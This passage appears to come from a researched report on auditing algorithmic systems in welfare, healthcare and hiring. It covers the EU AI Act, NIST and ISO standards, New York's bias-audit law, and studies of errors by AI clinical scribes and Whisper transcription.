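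The Amsterdam case supports the argument for examining outcomes. The reporters had the code, the documents and several versions of the model, but they could not check the city's claims about bias until they had results for real applicants. The model's 15 inputs looked harmless, and the reversal in its bias appeared only in the pilot data.

But Galdon Clavell and Magaard would have struggled to find the most serious faults in the child-welfare model they audited if their own audit had looked only at outcomes. The ministry gave them broad access to its data, which let them learn that the model predicted separation from the family and that it scored children whom the developers had left out of training. The Medicare study measured the outcome well, but without the companies' internal records nobody can say how much of the drop came from the AI.

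Outcome data are not necessarily easier to get, either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that often nobody collects them. Denmark overwrites them, and in Amsterdam European privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, even though it wanted to help. The city instead gave Lighthouse Reports a form of remote access. The reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back only the totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city not to invent the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, which is a reason to keep a fixed copy of the data and code for auditors.

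If an auditor can't get everything, the best first requests are probably for a description of what the model predicts and whom it was trained on, and for the number of right and wrong flags in each group. The agency can provide both without publishing anyone's file. UDK's worry about fraudsters is some reason not to release a full formula, but a table of error rates would hardly help anyone cheat. The agency can provide those numbers only if it has already recorded its flags and their results and kept them.

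## 2020 to 2026: Audit duties are written into standards and law

Amsterdam's bias tests of Smart Check were largely voluntary. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers, standards bodies and legislators tried to make such checks routine by writing down what organisations should, and sometimes must, examine. Most of their rules concern how an organisation builds and manages its AI, and few require anyone to measure how often a system is wrong about the people it scores.

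### An internal audit, stage by stage

Liu and colleagues adapted their hospital procedure from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), in which Raji and others explain how a company's own auditors could examine a system before launch. The paper uses the example of an invented consulting firm with two clients, one that wants a tool to screen for child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

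In the scoping stage, the auditors read the project proposal, compare it with the company's stated principles and look for similar systems elsewhere, but do little work on the system itself. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Developers may not notice their own assumptions, so the review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups.

In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is working on the system, interview them and begin a failure mode analysis. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could end in a child's death. Statistics can't settle which error the developers should work harder to avoid. The paper treats this as a choice about values, which the company has to state openly.

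The auditors next collect documents. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the developers write it. The ministry behind the child-welfare model could have learned from an honest datasheet that the developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the data.

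In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. With the child-abuse tool, they would submit family profiles, varying details that tend to go with race or income. They rank the failures by likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They agree on repairs with the developers, write a report and keep a file from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth can go ahead once the developers have trained it on more varied faces and made the smile trigger optional. The child-abuse project may have to stop. Few of the later standards and laws are as clear that an audit can lead to a project being stopped.

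The paper leaves open the difficult question of how close the error rates of different groups must be for a system to be acceptable. It also acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that their work can turn into reputation management. Internal audits have controlled risk well in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but outside regulators check those industries too. Both clients in the paper's example are invented, so it shows how the process would run but doesn't show that the process finds failures other methods miss.

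### NIST's four functions

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including who is responsible for AI risks, how staff are trained and how it deals with suppliers. The other functions apply to particular systems. Under Map, a hospital would write down what its sepsis alarm is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it would choose figures such as the detection rate and check them before launch and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it would decide which risks to tackle first, whether to use the alarm and what to do when it fails.

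The Measure function of NIST's framework comes closest to an audit of behaviour. The framework recommends involving independent assessors, or at least staff who did not build the system. But each organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a hospital whose alarm catches 33% of sepsis cases can follow the framework as faithfully as one whose alarm catches 80%. NIST does not certify compliance, so buyers can judge a supplier's claim to follow the framework only by the test results the supplier is willing to share.

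### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers similar topics, and outsiders can certify that an organisation meets it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. The organisation must assess its AI systems' risks and possible effects on people. It must also choose controls from a standard list, justify any it leaves out, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

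A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and looks at a sample of records, then certifies that the management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may be a single product or department. The certificate does not cover whether any model is accurate or fair. A hospital running Epic's first sepsis model could get a certificate if it had recorded how many cases the model missed, put someone in charge of the risk and decided to accept it.

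ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. Certifiers must show that their auditors understand AI as well as auditing, and they must allow enough time for each audit. The general standard also bars them from consulting on the systems they certify. Their clients may not put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified. That rule should settle what the certificate means, but buyers can still misread it.

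### The case for certifying management

The case for management standards is stronger than their critics usually acknowledge. A test shows how a model behaved on the day, but not whether anyone will repeat the test after the next update. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that partly blame a control software update that went into service without adequate review. Testing the earlier version more thoroughly would not have helped. A management audit checks that someone is responsible for reviewing such changes.

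Good management also makes other audits possible. An auditor who had asked the Danish agency UDK for the previous year's fraud flags and their results would have discovered, without doing any statistics, that the agency was overwriting the records.

A large hospital may run dozens of models from different suppliers, and testing each one on local patients takes data and skilled staff. A certifier can examine the procedures that the models share in one audit. Certification also lets buyers compare suppliers against the same requirements, whereas the sepsis studies are harder to compare because they used different patients, thresholds and definitions of sepsis. Audits of how systems behave are still very rare in many countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years.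 Certification has not made up for this shortage, since nearly all the certifiers and certified organisations are in the Global North.

The main criticism is that a certifier mostly examines paperwork that the client has written. Each organisation also chooses its own measures and limits, so results can't be compared across organisations even though the requirements can. Even if the ministry behind the child-welfare model had carefully documented its decision to predict separation from the family, the target would still have been wrong.

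Both arguments are right, because a certificate gives some reassurance that an organisation will remember to monitor its systems, but very little that it will monitor the right things. A hospital or welfare office that receives a certificate from a supplier should ask for its scope, and for the detection rate and precision that the certified procedures achieved for each group. If the supplier doesn't have these figures, the certificate gives little reassurance.

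### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. An authority that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did, can be both.

*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists purposes that make an AI system high-risk. The list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. It also covers systems that assess risk and set prices in health insurance, classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients. In migration, it covers systems that assess the risk a person poses or help officials examine asylum applications. Under a separate rule, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk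 if the law on devices already requires an outside assessment.

The table shows how this works for some typical systems. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | High-risk? | Who assesses it before launch | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag on benefit claims | Yes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients, without clinical assessment | Yes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
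| Help in deciding asylum applications | Yes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote facial recognition | Yes | The provider if it has fully applied the official standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical device that needs outside assessment under device law | Yes | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Summary of a benefits interview that the case handler can check | Exempt | The provider documents why it is exempt | Not applicable |

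The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance states that a listed system remains high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. A fraud flag is high-risk even if a case handler investigates it, because the flag determines whose claim faces delay and scrutiny. Smart Check and Rotterdam's fraud score would both have been classed as high-risk.

The Commission's exemption for summaries is less convincing. It covers software that transcribes and summarises an interview, if the case handler is present and can check the result. But a busy case handler may not check, and may rely on a summary that leaves out a decisive fact.

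The boundaries can also depend on who pays for care. If a public authority used AI to screen applications for treatment, as Medicare's contractors do in the United States, the system would be high-risk. But the guidance excludes software that handles private health insurance claims from the insurance category, because verifying a claim is different from setting a price.

Child protection does not appear on the list by name. A score like the one Eticas audited would be covered only if it counted as a judgement of eligibility for an essential public service, which is arguable when its purpose is to choose which families to visit. The entries on benefits and migration apply only to systems used by or on behalf of public authorities or EU bodies. An aid agency's own score for deciding which refugees receive cash would fall outside both. The humanitarian sector has begun to write its own rules,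 such as the SAFE AI framework.

### When providers may assess themselves

Most systems in this field will not need an outside assessment under the Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones follow a procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies will also evaluate systems for social welfare, employment and education, but Article 43 gives notified bodies no such role for the non-biometric systems on the Annex III list.

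Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the provider's procedure. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, which include rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. In audit terms, this is a first-party audit, and much of it concerns management.

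The rules are stricter for biometric systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the official standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must do it. If the system is for an immigration or asylum authority, the public body that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

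The rules for medical devices are stricter still, because a notified body has to check that the device meets the AI requirements as part of its ordinary assessment. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform that would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could later restore some of those requirements through more detailed rules. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026).

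Even where the Act requires an assessment, it gives little detail on how to do it. Davis and colleagues complain that it does not specify which parts of a system auditors should examine or which qualities they should evaluate. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no number, so a provider that assesses itself will have considerable freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

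### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Deployers that are public bodies, or private organisations providing public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most high-risk systems on the Annex III list, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. The Commission's *Recital 96* page lists health care, social services and housing among these public services. Banks and insurers must also carry out the assessment before using such systems for credit scores or for pricing life or health insurance.

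A welfare office that uses a fraud score would have to describe how caseworkers use the flags, and how long and how often it plans to use the system. It would list the groups the system is likely to affect and the harm each could suffer, such as losing income during an investigation. It would also explain who supervises the system and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

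These are sensible questions, but the office can answer all of them without calculating an error rate. Amsterdam did a similar assessment before its pilot and still didn't foresee that the bias would change direction. An impact assessment is a prediction about a system, so somebody needs to compare it with the results later.

The public will see only part of these assessments. Deployers must report the results to the supervising authority, and public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. For migration and asylum systems, the database entry is not public and omits the summary, so less information will reach the people with the least power to object.

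### What applies in December 2026

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The dates were changed mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025.

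Systems already in use by those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier may keep selling new copies of an old model if the design stays the same. This exemption fits poorly with what hospitals have learned about drift, which can make a model less accurate even when its design hasn't changed.

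The amendment also simplified the impact assessment. Deployers may refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of writing them again, and the EU's AI Office will produce a template questionnaire. This will save work, but it will also make it easier to fill in the form without thinking hard about the system.

Organisations often need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias, but privacy law normally stops them from using it. The Act already had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, which could help auditors considerably. A hospital or benefits agency may now use such data to find and correct serious bias if other data would not be sufficient. Under the law, this exception creates no duty to look for bias.

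But the conditions may hinder outside auditors. The organisation must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Read literally, these rules would prevent it from sharing the records with an independent researcher and make the test hard to repeat later. Outsiders may be able to expect no more than the arrangement in Amsterdam, where reporters wrote the tests and city staff ran them.

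### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion rather than health or welfare, but researchers and state auditors have measured how well its audit duty works. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

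The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. It is a disparity ratio with a fixed comparison group. In the following hypothetical example, a tool screens 400 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
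| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

Overall, the tool selects 40% of the men and 34% of the women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white ones is also 0.85. Both are above 0.8, the traditional rule-of-thumb minimum in American employment law, so the tool seems acceptable when sex and race are checked separately, but the ratio for Black women is only 0.70.

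The city's rules also require the auditor to report results for combined groups, which is consistent with work like *Gender Shades* and may have been influenced by it. But an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law doesn't require tests for age or disability. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty and may keep using the tool.

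If the tool produces a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. This count can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

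The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool makes good choices. A tool that picked candidates at random would score very well. This is partly unavoidable in hiring, since nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. A welfare office that investigates the cases it flags learns which flags were right, so a similar law for benefits could require it to publish the precision for each group.

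Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the duty applies only if a tool largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. The title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the law.

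*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 people who worked in or studied this new business. The interviewees said lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their products exempt. They also said auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and suppliers, even though the audit was compulsory. The group was small, but its views fit what the students found.

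In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

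Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because a rejected candidate seldom knows that a tool scored her, let alone that its audit is missing. The city could have given inspectors a list to check by requiring every employer to declare whether it used a covered tool and to explain any exemption it claimed.

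## 2023 to 2026: Generative AI writes clinical and case notes

The European exemption for interview summaries assumes that a case handler will check the text. Doctors and caseworkers now use generative AI to write notes, letters and court reports that other people act on, usually on the same assumption that someone will check them. The main example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. More than 40% of Australian doctors use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026).

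A note has no threshold or AUC, so auditors can't test it the way they test a risk score. They have to compare it with what people said and decide which differences matter, and they disagree widely about that.

### How a scribe writes a note

A microphone records the consultation, and a speech-recognition model transcribes it. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then picks out what seems relevant and arranges it under the usual headings of a clinical note: what the patient reported, what the clinician found on examination, the diagnosis and the plan. The clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft.

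*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that an AI scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, so the track record of older dictation software is a poor guide to the errors a scribe will make. The examples below come from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, as reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

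| Error | What happens | Example from England |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The software mishears a word | A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name |
| Invention, or hallucination | The software adds something nobody said | A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed |
| Omission | The software leaves something out | A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication |

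Readers can't tell from the finished note whether an error, such as a wrong drug name, came from the speech model or from the language model that rewrote the transcript. A small omission can do as much damage as an invention. One patient was told of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the first word of the result "null demyelination".

### Whisper invents sentences during silences

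The best-known study of invented text covered only the speech-recognition stage. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, a speech model OpenAI released in September 2022, on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. All the recordings already had human transcripts.

The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They expected invented text to change from run to run, so they looked for transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than the human version, then checked them by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter the first time and one about egg wash the second time. This method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs, so the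 count is probably too low.

Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false web address. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Pauses seem to explain much of the gap. About 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others, and longer silences predicted more invented text even after the researchers adjusted for aphasia. Medical consultations also have silences, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

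When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them. Chance would explain some of this drop but not most of it, because the counts imply that Whisper had invented text for 125 of the recordings in both earlier runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same recordings. This comparison is biased against Whisper, because the researchers had picked the recordings for Whisper's failures and would have missed any on which only a rival failed.

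Whisper has continued to produce text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% on another set of such recordings and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. These rates can't be compared with the 1.4%, which comes from recordings of people talking.

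### How often do scribes get a note wrong?

Published error rates for AI-written notes range from about 1% to nearly every note. *Beyond human ears* mentions hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% and explains that studies define hallucination differently. The rate also depends on whether a study counts sentences or whole notes. In the largest study of individual sentences, 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained a hallucination. If each note had 20 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. The share would be lower if hallucinations cluster in a few notes, but a vendor could still truthfully advertise a rate "under 2%" while many of its notes contained one.

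In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the counting method matters. They gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, most of them recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, and got 565 notes. AI models flagged 5,898 errors in the notes that seemed important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one real failure.

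Many of the failures involved allergies, medication or invented patient identities. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied some of the missing details in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Two of the scribes also documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

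The researchers then took a sample of the proposed errors and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. The strict standard probably misses real errors. In a blind check, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, but also judged all nine of the rejected errors checked to be genuine.

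This makes it hard to compare scribes across studies. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own, but 23.1% in theirs. Results are much closer when studies measure the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and doctors who checked 356 of their own drafts in a hospital pilot reported them in 18%. The pilot, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, also asked the doctors to look for hallucinations and biased language.

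Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so a fair test compares AI notes with human ones. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which 30 blinded raters scored notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. The AI notes were worse on every aspect of quality. But in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared only 18 pairs of notes, AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. Both studies used versions of a rating scale on which two raters of the same notes hardly agreed in an earlier test.

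### What clinicians gain

AI scribes seem to make doctors' work less tiring. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, including one that assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with either scribe reported a lower workload, according to the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies.

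The most striking figure, from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, rests on weaker evidence. Burnout among clinicians in six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group, and people may feel better for the first month with any new tool.

AI scribes save a modest amount of time in routine use. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. The 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a larger effect in simulated visits, where the share of the visit spent on notes fell from 36.3% to 11.2%, but the visits did not become significantly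 shorter.

### Ontario tests 20 scribes and approves them all

Ontario's Ministry of Health started a programme to bring AI scribes into doctors' offices and clinics. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved vendors, though health providers may also buy from others. The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined this process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published in May 2026.

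Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations judged the resulting notes. The auditor's office read their comments and counted the problems, but did not test the scribes itself. Supply Ontario, as the buyer, had therefore carried out a second-party audit, and the auditor, a third party with legal access to the files, made the results public.

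| Problem in the test notes | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Every approved system had at least one of these problems. Some of the inventions were additions to the treatment plan, such as a blood test or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned. Notes also stated that there were "no masses found", although the recordings contained no discussion of masses. This kind of invention is more dangerous because a doctor who later reads the note may decide not to look for a tumour.

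These figures count the systems that made each mistake, not how often they made it. With only two recordings, nobody can tell whether a scribe that got a drug wrong does so in half of its notes or one in a hundred. The auditor did not publish which system made which mistake, so a doctor choosing from the list can't use the results to avoid the worst ones.

### How a system could pass with no points for accuracy

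Bidders first had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements. In the second stage, Supply Ontario scored those that had done so out of 530 points, and a bidder needed 371 to win approval. The table combines the sub-criteria that the auditor listed separately.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls (including 10 for bias controls) | 130 | 89 |
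| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Systems needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A system that got zero for accuracy could still score 510, and one that also got zero for security and bias controls could score 407. Presence in Ontario was worth more points than those three criteria combined, so a vendor without it would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

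In practice, the average approved vendor scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed comfortably without those 12.

Supply Ontario accepted the auditor's recommendation to set minimum scores in future. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together were enough. This defence is weak because the first stage relied on the vendors' own declarations, and no one verified that they met the mandatory requirements.

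The rest of the process also relied on vendors' word. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or certificate on their security, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. Vendors could promise to send missing documents later. When reports arrived, the evaluators did not check whether they covered risks specific to AI. Even a complete set of documents would have covered how vendors protect data, but not how accurate their notes are. Vendors had to describe how they control bias, but they did not have to supply test results, for instance on patients with different accents.

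Vendors produced the test notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe got the drug wrong in 60% of attempts, a vendor that ran it five times would get the drug right at least once about 92% of the time. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, but because it was possible, the results may overstate the systems' accuracy. Supply Ontario has agreed to consider live demonstrations.

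The auditor cited England as a better example because its health service tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices. But this rule offers limited protection. The national register that opened in January 2026 listed 19 suppliers that had certified themselves, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), and Stanciuc reports that the medicines regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices.

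### The minister's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, answered that the hallucinations had come up only in testing and that doctors always review the notes before making a decision. He also said that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. Spence replied that scribes were already in use and that her doctor had used one during a recent visit. She said she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

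The errors arose in testing, but the province then approved the systems that made them. A better argument for the minister is that the products may have improved since. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted that the findings apply to tools available up to the summer of 2025. However, Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes in August 2026 and still found serious errors about medication, though the three scribes they studied may not be on Ontario's list.

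The time savings the minister claimed look too high. At the rate measured in the American study, a doctor with 40 hours of scheduled appointments would save about 80 minutes a week. Ontario's doctors may have started with more paperwork, but the minister gave no source for a figure around four or five times as large.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

The claim that doctors review the notes matters most because nearly every health system that uses scribes depends on it. If 31% of drafts contain a serious error, as Fox and colleagues found, and doctors correct four out of five of these drafts, about 6% of signed notes would still contain a serious error. If doctors correct only half, about 15% would.

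The most direct way to find the real share would be to plant known errors in draft notes and count how many of those errors doctors correct. None of the scribe studies described here did this, so the evidence is indirect.

Doctors catch some errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI scribes cut note-writing time by about 9.5% but made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of British family doctors, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications. More than half of the users still rated the notes better than standard ones. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so such surveys can't show how many they miss.

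Patients' complaints show that some errors in AI-written notes reach the finished record. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says its research began after people told their local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Stanciuc reports that it was often patients who noticed the errors. If a patient finds an error in a finished record or letter, the clinician either missed it or didn't check. Complaints don't show how often this happens, though, and patients will miss errors too, especially in notes they never see.

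Doctors are likely to miss some errors when they review an AI scribe's notes, because they are as prone to automation bias as anyone else and the mistakes come in the same fluent prose as the rest of the note. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. When Fox and colleagues showed clinicians confirmed errors next to the transcript, the clinicians agreed that they were errors in 32 of 33 cases. But confirming an error that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it at the end of a clinic.

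Careful checking also uses up the time that scribes are supposed to save. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours and saves 16 minutes gains 48 seconds per patient, so spending one more minute on each note would cancel the gain. Doctors may also get worse at checking notes as they lose practice. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports a review's warning that scribes may weaken clinicians' skills and take away chances to learn clinical reasoning.

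In Ontario, guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had. The auditor recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it was feasible. A compulsory tick box would record who was responsible, but a tired doctor can tick it without reading the note. It would be more useful to highlight drugs, allergies and examination findings, link each one to the moment in the recording that supports it, and check a random sample of signed notes against the recordings. On this evidence, review by doctors reduces the harm from scribes by an unknown amount, and the minister was wrong to treat it as an answer to the test results.

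### Staff use tools nobody has approved

Ontario knew which AI scribes it had approved, but it had much less control over the AI tools its own civil servants used. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of the government's 55,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites. A Microsoft security tool rated 244 of these sites five or lower out of ten, which the auditor treated as unsafe.

The government had approved one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat. If staff open it correctly, what they type stays within the government's own system. Copilot accounted for only 6% of staff's use of generative AI sites, and other popular sites made up the rest. Only 3% of staff had taken the voluntary course on using AI responsibly. Crawford insisted that public servants do use Copilot, but the usage figures came from his own ministry. The ministry has since blocked high-risk sites and reports about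 23,000 monthly Copilot users, which the auditor has not verified.

The ministry could see which sites staff visited but had no controls to monitor what they did there, such as uploading someone's health details. The 94% therefore measures exposure to a risk, not actual leaks. A leak did occur at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, when an unapproved transcription tool used by a former staff member recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

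### A child-protection report in Victoria

The clearest case of damage to a record's content comes from Australia. In 2023, a child-protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court, which was deciding how to protect a young child. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the case.

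The court report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". ChatGPT had presented evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting. A check that every fact in the report had a source would have missed this error, because the doll was real. Only someone who compared the two passages and understood the case could have caught it.

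The worker did not catch the error, although they claimed to check and edit what ChatGPT produced. The team manager, who was also responsible for judging the risk, missed it too and signed the report, which went to court. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read the report before another hearing and noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The lawyer found the error partly because the prose sounded wrong, a clue that better writing by newer models would remove. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and the error did not change any decision about the child.

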